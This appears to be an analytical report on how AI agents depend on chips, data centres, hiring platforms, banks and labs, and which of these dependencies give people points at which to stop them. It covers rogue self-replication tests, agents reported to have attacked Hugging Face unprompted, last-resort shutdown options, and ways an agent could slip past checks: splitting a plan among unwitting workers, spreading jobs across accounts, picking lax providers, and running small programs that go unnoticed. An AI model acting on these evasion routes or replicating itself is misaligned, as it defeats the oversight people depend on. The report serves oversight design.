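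Published figures on chip lifetimes mostly describe how long a chip is worth running. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimate that a chip is good for 18 months to three years of training large models, and for several more years of lighter work. According to AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), investors worry that the chips and data centres the industry spent about $400 billion on that year will become obsolete too soon. A chip is obsolete when a newer one does the same work so cheaply that the old one isn't worth running. This matters much less to an agent that only has to keep going than to investors, because an obsolete chip can still work. Fortune (2025) reports that eight-year-old TPUs, Google's AI chips, were still in full use.

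### A few large sites or many small ones

Frontier AI companies train and run their models at very large sites. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among AI data centres in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If it drew that much power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. That is about 2 per cent of the 415 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated all the world's data centres used in 2024, which was about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity.

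Chips are also scarce, as the eight-year-old TPUs suggest. Fortune reports that China's supply of AI chips is several times smaller than that of the United States and several generations behind, and that a black market helps to fill the gap. A shortage makes it harder for an agent to gather a lot of computing power unnoticed, because few owners have good chips sitting idle.

Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, according to Vox, so shutting down one site would not stop a frontier model like these. This is only a small obstacle for the developer, which controls the weights and can end every run at every site, but it would be a larger one for a government acting without the developer's help.

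The developer may also be reluctant to switch off a model, because doing so cuts off everyone who uses it. When Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, went down one day in June, posts on its users' forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many people described anxiety, lost sleep or other signs of withdrawal. OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the Hugging Face attack more easily because the model was internal. A company that sold the same model to banks and hospitals would have to weigh their losses against a danger it might not yet understand.

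An open-weight model, such as the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in its investigation, is one whose weights the developer has published. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, the developer of a closed model loses the power to switch off a given level of ability within a year, because somebody will have published weights that are about as good.

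A model with open weights won't run on every computer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. One with eight billion weights fits on a good gaming graphics card but is much less capable. People can also split the work between computers in different places. Fortune cites a research note on "distributed AI", which links spare chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency servers. Such a network can be slower than a data centre but harder to disable.

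Publishing the weights therefore means that stopping every copy would involve many more owners, buildings and power connections. The slow links in the supply chain stay the same, because all the copies run on chips from the same few factories and their owners buy replacement chips from the same suppliers.

### Agents that obtain their own computers

An agent could also escape its operator's control by setting up a copy of itself on other computers. In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR analysed this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) describes it as one of several scenarios in which an AI spreads across the world's computers through the internet and coordinates its copies. Much of the evidence on whether agents could do this has come out since.

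The most systematic evidence comes from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests by the UK AI Security Institute. They cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access afterwards. Some tests involve passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

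The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in a sealed environment and used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The institute thinks they would be unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had not seen any model try unprompted. It reasons that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail.

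An agent that averages 60 per cent on separate tasks would complete the whole sequence far less often. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The later stages are harder, so the true figure for those models was probably lower. But an agent can try again, and how many tries it gets depends on how often a failed attempt gives it away, which a sealed test can't measure.

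The institute's results cover models released up to October 2025. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face and got onto other people's machines, something agents had mostly done in simulations until then. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the lack of unprompted attempts in earlier tests is less reassuring.

Those agents did not need to keep a large model running on the machines they entered. A large model would have been harder to hide. A short program uses little power and may go unnoticed for months, as the Medicare intrusion did. A large model needs a dozen or more expensive chips for as long as it runs. The chips' owner is likely to notice that they are busy, and whoever pays for a cloud account sees the bill. An agent could use a smaller model to avoid attention, but it would lose much of its ability. An agent that rents computers openly faces whatever identity checks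 the cloud provider makes.

### How much of the economy would have to run without people

Even an agent with its own computers would need people to maintain them. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it no longer needs people for this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she imagines that a plague kills everyone. Self-sufficient AI systems could then repair their equipment, run the power stations, and expand by mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is nearly imminent. Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in the piece and writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it may never come. AI Impacts, a research group, says current systems are nowhere close.

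Meeting the two parts of Cotra's definition would take very different numbers of workers. Keeping existing chips going for a few years would take technicians, power station crews, and people who supply fuel and repair power lines. Replacing the chips would also take mines, chemical plants, machine-tool makers and chip factories, all with their own suppliers. Any headcount would depend on how far down the supply chain one counted. The US government's tables of trade between industries divide the economy into 402 industries, and a self-sufficient AI would need some version of a large share of them.

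The physicist Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the same tables in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do and can therefore operate robots. He adds up the materials, equipment, robots and chips that each industry would need, and estimates how fast the industries together could grow if they used all their output to expand. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of the output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months.

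Part of Binder's case is that robot labour would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of work around the clock. This calculation assumes that the robot gets as much done per hour as the worker, and it leaves out the cost of repairs and electricity.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder thinks that total production would take several years to double if such an AI arrived today, because few robots exist and the machine tools to make more are in short supply. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Power, which already limits data centres, would therefore be among the slower things to expand.

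Jones and Tonetti's much slower forecast doesn't necessarily contradict this, because in it machines take over tasks gradually, while Binder assumes an AI that can do them all from the start. He writes that current systems are not close to such an AI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Binder has a reasonable answer to the concern that tasks that resist automation would cause a labour shortage, but it doesn't show that AI could be self-sufficient. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But the economy would still stop if those workers refused. An AI could direct an enormous industrial economy and still depend on, say, the technicians who service the machines in chip factories.

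In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 post from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI first to make human workers more productive by directing them, and then robots to build more robots. At the start, the number of robots would double every few years, much as sales of solar panels and electric cars have. They think it could double in one year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour.

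Manufacturers tend to get better at making something as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the doubling time falls tenfold for every one to five factors of ten by which robot production grows. They put the number of humanoid robots built so far at under 100,000. If robots used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, nine factors of ten more than today. On the cautious assumption that each tenfold fall takes five factors of ten, the doubling time would drop from a year to a few days. On the boldest assumption, that it takes only one, the doubling time would drop to less than a second, which suggests that the method breaks down at that end. They also warn that factories and other equipment may not improve as fast as robots do.

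Readers of the post raised several objections, and the most useful ones concern the first few years.

One reader noted that a solar panel takes between one and four years to collect the energy used to make it, and concluded that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself faster than that. The limit is slightly looser. If panels collected that energy in one year and new ones went to work as soon as they were finished, the factory could double about every eight months. But it would also need energy for everything else it builds and storage for cloudy weeks, and the reader thought doubling would actually take years. Another reader correctly replied that some plants, such as duckweed, double within days, so no law of physics forbids a much faster cycle, but no solar panel on sale works that way.

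Another reader said that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. One of the two researchers answered that a three-year wait doesn't stop robots from doubling every year, since each round of construction can include eight times as many mines as the last. This works once the rounds are under way, but the first still takes three years, and until then the robots have only existing mines to draw on. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. The delay in getting new ore is a bigger problem than higher costs.

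The same researcher conceded that the estimate assumes all output goes into further growth. Only about 20 per cent does today, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

The objections lengthen the early estimates from about a year per doubling to several years, but they do not rule out growth on this scale. Even on Binder's figures, the economy would still need people for some years after the arrival of an AI that can do all cognitive work. During those years, people's refusal to work would still have an effect, though the effect would shrink as robots took over, and one group of workers might agree to do what another had refused.

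### Options of last resort

Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, considers a worst case in which an AI has spread around the world, threatens humanity, and can survive without human maintainers. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre. His findings therefore have little bearing on an agent whose location is known. He thinks local measures would probably be better against such an agent.

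A government would also have to work out who or what was attacking it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

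The first option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" systems that would find and delete it. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But a hunter independent enough to win might itself be hard to control. Vermeer considers the idea speculative, but relatively more likely to work than the other two.

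The second is to explode nuclear weapons at the edge of space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive better than the power grid that everybody else depends on. Other nuclear powers might also interpret the explosions as the start of a war and fire back.

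The third option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks one country probably couldn't do. He examines three ways to try:

- Network operators could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. This would need nearly all the largest operators to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch it off. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
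- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 cables, in service or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

All three would at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to find and remove every copy. Vermeer concludes that none of the technical options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together in advance, and that preventing a crisis matters most.

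People would suffer most of the harm from an internet shutdown. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations among the functions that depend on the internet, and expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm. Teams hunting for the AI's remaining copies would also have to coordinate without the internet. An electromagnetic pulse attack could wreck the power grid, along with the computers and communications that people would need to fight whatever survived. If the AI had shielded robots and backups, the attack might leave people worse off against it than before.

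## Which dependencies work as chokepoints for oversight

Shutting down the internet or a power grid would stop an agent, but it would also do great harm to everyone else. A good chokepoint lets people stop one job without disrupting others, as the postal clerk could in the parcel errand. Most of an agent's other dependencies don't give people that much control.

### Four questions to ask of any step

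1. Can the agent avoid this step?
2. How many providers offer it?
3. Can the person there see what it is for?
4. Can that person refuse and report it?

An agent can't hire people without a way to pay them, but it can choose among thousands of banks and payment companies. One careful bank makes little difference if another doesn't check its customers. Suppose 95 per cent of providers check their customers properly. An agent that tries 20 at random still has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't, and an agent that looks for careless providers will have a better chance.

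Reporting an agent's request is usually more useful than refusing it, because a report can reach someone with the power to stop the agent, while a refusal only delays it until it asks somebody else. When the software maintainer in AISI's test rejected the malicious code, the agent considered trying again under a new name.

| Step | Can the agent avoid it? | Providers | Can anyone there see the purpose? | Can they refuse and report? |
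|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring through a platform | Yes, through other sites or direct contact | Many | The worker sees one task, and the platform sees all of an account's tasks | Yes, though few have a duty to |
| Payment | Rarely | Thousands | The bank sees names and amounts | Yes, and the law requires reports |
| Gene synthesis | With difficulty | Few compared with banks | Largely, from the order itself | Yes |
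| Remote laboratories | Yes, through a laboratory that its owner controls | Few | Partly, from the procedure | Yes |
| Cloud computing | Yes, if its owner has chips | A few large ones and many small ones | Hardly, unless the provider also runs the model | Yes |
| Programmable devices | Often | Many | No | They can refuse unsafe commands |
| Data centres and power | No | Few at any one place | No | They can cut the supply but have nothing to report |

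### Hiring platforms and the banks behind them

A hiring platform can see every job an account posts, while each worker sees only one. In February, an automated system used two separate keys to connect to RentAHuman and posted seven jobs asking people to phone the same public library, according to Mehta and Deshkumar. The calls were probably harmless, but the site could have spotted the pattern if it had looked.

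Few laws require platforms to check what a job is for. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what their users post. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put a directive on platform work into national law. It requires labour platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and to have a human make any decision to close a worker's account. The directive doesn't require anyone to ask about a job's purpose, and because it covers platforms that organise the work, it may not apply to a site that only connects workers with clients.

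RentAHuman co-founder Alexander Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that users label themselves as agents or humans, and that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. YeckehZaare, who studied the site's listings in May, told the same reporter that the public data offers no way to verify these labels. In December, RentAHuman's home page advised people to check a worker's verification before choosing one, but it described no similar check on the people who post jobs.

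There is little evidence that the site's processes catch anything, although a simple set of rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. The site also cannot count on workers to ask questions. Somebody completed a job that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it, even though the listing gave no reason.

Payment is harder to avoid. According to the JURIST commentary, RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a bank has normally identified somebody behind each job. Only 13 of the 303 jobs in the February study were priced in cryptocurrency.

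Banks in the United States and the EU must verify who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. Most other countries have committed to similar international standards, so this rule has far wider coverage than any other on the list. However, a bank sees only a name and an amount. US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions only if they involve $5,000 or more, which is 200 times the median price of a job in the February study. Most agents also pay with their owner's card, so to the bank the payment looks like a normal purchase by the owner.

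Bank checks have a poor record against crime in general. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The estimate is old and doesn't measure how many crimes the checks deter. The checks are probably most useful after a crime, when an investigator needs to know who paid.

### DNA orders and remote laboratories

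Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send. Whatever a customer claims, the company can learn much about an order's purpose by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. This makes gene synthesis a better chokepoint than bank transfers. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, but most buyers depend on these companies.

Governments regulate suppliers of synthetic DNA less strictly than they could. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen their orders and customers. The policy applied only to those buyers, so companies selling to private customers had no equivalent duty. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. UK guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening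 in December 2025, but it would be binding only once enacted.

Many companies screen anyway. Members of the industry's main screening group say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. There is some evidence that screening works. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins, but after its makers updated it, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions the researchers judged most likely to work. The study tested software on a prepared set of sequences, so it doesn't show how often companies stop a real customer. Each company also sees only its own orders, unless companies share information.

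A remote laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Its staff can see the procedure and the materials, but they learn less from these than they would from a DNA sequence, because harmless and harmful work often use the same procedure. Laws on dangerous pathogens and exports apply to these laboratories as they do to others, but they restrict particular materials and impose no general duty to ask who the customer is or what an experiment is for. An agent that works inside its owner's automated laboratory, as Claude did at Genentech, wouldn't use an outside provider.

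### Computers, devices and electricity

A cloud company can cut off a customer in seconds, but it usually can't see what the customer is doing with the rented computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful AI models. The proposal didn't cover American customers, and the department hadn't finalised it by late 2025. EU rules for cloud companies mainly concern the companies' own security. China requires real names for many internet services, which ties an account to a person but doesn't reveal what the account is for.

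An identity check would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' model ran on OpenAI's own computers. It also would not stop an agent whose owner has a powerful enough computer at home.

The company that runs a model can see much more than the company that rents out the chips. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts how, in November 2025, Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. By then, the hackers had already succeeded against a small number of their targets. No model provider monitors people who use a downloaded open-weight model.

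Programmable devices can reject commands outside their limits, but they can't detect the purpose of a permitted command. The command to heat a sample to 60 degrees is the same whatever the sample contains. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to make machines safe for the people around them, but it doesn't control who may send commands. A new regulation with more focus on software applies from January 2027. Devices also need to keep a log so that there is something to report.

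Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system with safety cut-outs, limited to approved procedures, may deserve more trust than an agent that has a less consequential job but also has passwords and unrestricted network access. An approved list works because a person has considered each procedure in advance, though someone could still misuse an approved procedure.

Data centres and power companies have the most control over AI agents and the least information about them. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, for efficiency purposes. These reports could help a government find large sites in an emergency, but they wouldn't help anyone notice a harmful agent among a site's thousands of customers.

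### What many helpers are worth

An agent that needs a lot of people takes a risk with each of them. Suppose each hired person has a chance *q* of recognising and reporting a harmful plan, and that each acts independently. The chance that none of *n* people reports it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that each person reports, is 5 per cent, the chance that nobody reports is about 60 per cent with 10 people and about 8 per cent with 50. An agent that needs 50 informed helpers would therefore usually fail, even though 19 out of 20 of them would say nothing.

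The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it and on the assumption of independence. The table shows the chance that nobody reports under three sets of assumptions.

| People hired | 5 per cent each, independent | 0.5 per cent each, independent | 5 per cent on average, one shared employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 67% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% | 50% |
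| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 50% |

The second set applies when each worker sees only a harmless-looking fragment. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical client who wants to know someone's daily movements. An agent could ask one worker when a person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third which car is parked at a third address. None of them would see much sign of the plan. If splitting it up cuts each worker's chance of reporting it tenfold, the victim is less protected with 50 helpers than with 10 who know the plan.

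This limits what vigilant workers can catch, and it is the main reason to do some of the checking at the platform, where the separate jobs can be seen together. But an agent can also spread its jobs across several accounts or sites, so that no single platform sees the whole plan either.

The third set applies when the helpers share an employer. They all hear the same explanation, so a convincing one convinces everyone. Suppose that half the time nobody suspects anything, and the other half of the time each worker has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. Each worker's average chance of reporting is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports never falls below half, however many people the agent hires. Fear of losing a job, or a manager who ignores complaints, would have a similar effect. But colleagues can also talk to each other, so workers in one building might uncover a plan that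 strangers on a website could not.

The authorities also have to distinguish real reports from false alarms. If one of 10,000 projects were harmful, each project had 10 helpers, and one in a thousand helpers on harmless projects made a mistaken report, the authorities would receive reports about roughly 100 harmless projects. There would be a 40 per cent chance that the harmful project was also reported. To have that chance of finding it in time, they would have to investigate about 100 cases quickly.

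### Who answers when software hires someone

A worker who isn't paid, or who discovers that the job was part of a crime, first has to find out who the other party is. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The JURIST commentary points out that the contract must be with someone else, such as the developer, the platform or the company that owns the account. RentAHuman says that agents "hire" people, which doesn't identify that party.

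Agency law deals with people who act for others. If a landlord authorises an estate agent to let a flat, the lease the estate agent arranges binds the landlord. An AI agent does a similar job, but it isn't a person, so it isn't an agent in this legal sense. Courts can still treat it as its user's tool and hold the user to the deal, much as a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. That works if the user is known and the agent did roughly what the user wanted, but it is harder to apply when the agent posts a job that its owner neither wrote nor expected.

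Employment status depends partly on how much control the hiring side has. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers are "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. More recently, an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers, and France's top court reversed its earlier position after Uber changed its app. The JURIST commentary argues that software strengthens the worker's case because it specifies tasks exactly and leaves little room for judgment. This argument is reasonable for someone who works through an app all week, but weak for someone who spends ten minutes outside Porto City Hall and never hears from the client again. Even if a court found that such a person was an employee, it would still have to identify the human or company that employed them.

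Criminal law mostly requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which mainly discusses English law, applies the doctrine of innocent agency to hired workers. Under this doctrine, a person who unknowingly carries out part of somebody else's crime is an "innocent agent", and the person who arranged it is guilty as if they had done it themselves. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder, and the wife was not convicted. But a worker who knows the essential facts of a crime can be guilty of helping to commit it, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge.

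The doctrine works well when a human planned the crime, since responsibility passes up the chain to that person, but it fails if the chain ends with software. The paper describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and organise meetings. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. The workers may have known nothing, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

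The paper assesses the criminal liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. In one of the 20 results the party is clearly liable, in ten it might be, depending on what it knew or intended, and in nine it is not. Five of those nine results are for the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law. The people and companies are not liable in four of their 15 results, so there is a liability gap, but it is smaller than the total of nine suggests. The paper also notes that a careless user or developer might still be liable under the law of negligence.

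The paper also warns that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to blame the worker.

The paper proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, as one remedy. Developers would face it for risks to society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers do when their products leak, and users might face it as keepers of dangerous animals do. The paper also proposes extending it to workers for risks that are common knowledge. This could discourage reporting, because a worker who realises halfway through a job that it is suspicious would have to admit an offence in order to report it. A law of this kind would therefore need to protect workers who come forward. A worker paid €9 also can't be expected to investigate a client.

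### California's rule on dismissals

California has gone further than most places in requiring human involvement in one employment decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't confirm the result, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee may ask for a description of the data. The act doesn't define "primarily relies", so the term will probably lead to legal disputes. ITPro's *California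 bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the act.

In the dismissal at Andon Market, for example, if Andon Labs relied primarily on Luna's recommendation, somebody would have to check the attendance record and send the notice, both easy in so clear a case. Some accounts suggest that a manager had pushed Luna towards dismissal. If so, the act might hardly apply, because a human had in effect already decided.

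Newsom vetoed a broader bill the year before because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill treated independent contractors like employees and would make them more expensive for small businesses, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the 2025 version also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and required notice before an employer used a system. The new act leaves out these provisions.

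Those omissions matter for oversight because an agent with a harmful plan needs to hire people, probably as contractors, and rarely needs to fire them. The act protects people from losing a job to a software error, which is a good reason to have it, but it would not cover the painters Luna found on Yelp or most people on RentAHuman. The EU's AI Act has broader duties, including human oversight, for AI used in hiring and managing workers, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

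### Two gates worth adding

The hiring step would be a better chokepoint if workers were told when an AI is offering the job. That would help them judge the request and perhaps ask who approved it. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This rule covers conversations, but it may not help someone who reads a job listing on a website.

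Labels are easy to get wrong, however. In October, someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". But Pérez Colomé reports that a Hungarian artist who wanted to test RentAHuman had offered the money. Mehta and Deshkumar's proposal to show workers how each job arrived would be more reliable, though it would miss agents that use an ordinary web browser.

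A second gate would make a named person or company responsible for every job. Nobody would need to detect agents, because the rule would be the same whoever or whatever wrote the listing. An unpaid worker would have somebody to pursue, and would be less likely to be the only person the police could find. The rule would also deter some owners from letting their agents do as they like.

Workers can't tell from a name what a job is for, so this gate would do little to help them recognise a harmful plan. It also can't stop people who use stolen identities. If an honest owner's agent misbehaves, a better safeguard may be the one Mehta and Deshkumar suggest, in which the agent's own software asks for the owner's approval before posting certain kinds of job.

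### Objections

The most obvious objection to reviewing jobs is the cost. A reviewer who earns $24 an hour and spends five minutes on each job would add $2 per job, which is 8 per cent of the median price on RentAHuman in February and about a fifth of the fee for the Porto job. Reviewing only the 52 jobs that the simple rules flagged would add about 34 cents per job, averaged over all 303.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that agents make hundreds of decisions, so reviewing each one would make them very slow, that it is hard to say which decisions are critical, and that reviewers tend to start trusting the system. The first two points have less force when the decision is to hire a person, because hiring is easy to identify and a job that takes somebody an afternoon can wait five minutes for review. The tendency of reviewers to approve whatever they see is harder to answer, and it gets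 worse if nearly everything they see is harmless.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Somebody might hire a helper for medical or family reasons and not want a stranger to know their name. The platform could hold the name and release it only under a court order, similar to the identity binding that some researchers propose for agents. People would then have to trust the platform with their documents. They might hesitate to trust RentAHuman, because Die Zeit reported that a researcher could read the site's internal data without a password.

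Checks also cost workers income. The JURIST commentary describes signing up from Iran and being told by the site that bounties weren't available there. It argues that automated compliance checks tend to block far more people than sanctions law requires, and that the people they shut out often have few other ways to earn foreign income. Oddly, the site could refuse a worker because of a country while letting through a job with no stated purpose. A rule on responsible posters should therefore put the burden of proof on the poster, but even that would discourage some honest ones. In the February study, each filled place drew at least 100 applications, so workers would notice the loss of any jobs.

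The last objection is that agents, or the people behind them, would move elsewhere, such as to sites in other countries, messaging apps or ordinary freelance platforms. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 per cent of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. They classed about 12 per cent of RentAHuman's jobs that way, so a law aimed only at marketplaces for AI agents would cover a small and possibly less abusive part of the trade. They also cite studies showing that anonymous online markets tend to reappear after the police close them.

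An agent that moved elsewhere would lose a large pool of applicants and the escrow that makes strangers willing to work for it. Still, the objection is a good reason to attach the duty to payment instead of to one kind of website. Job sites that take cards or bank transfers already depend on a company that has checked somebody's identity. If each site had to keep a record linking that identity to every job, investigators could trace a job posted on an ordinary freelance site as easily as one on RentAHuman. The records wouldn't cover jobs paid for in cryptocurrency or cash, and they wouldn't expose a plan that nobody thinks to investigate.
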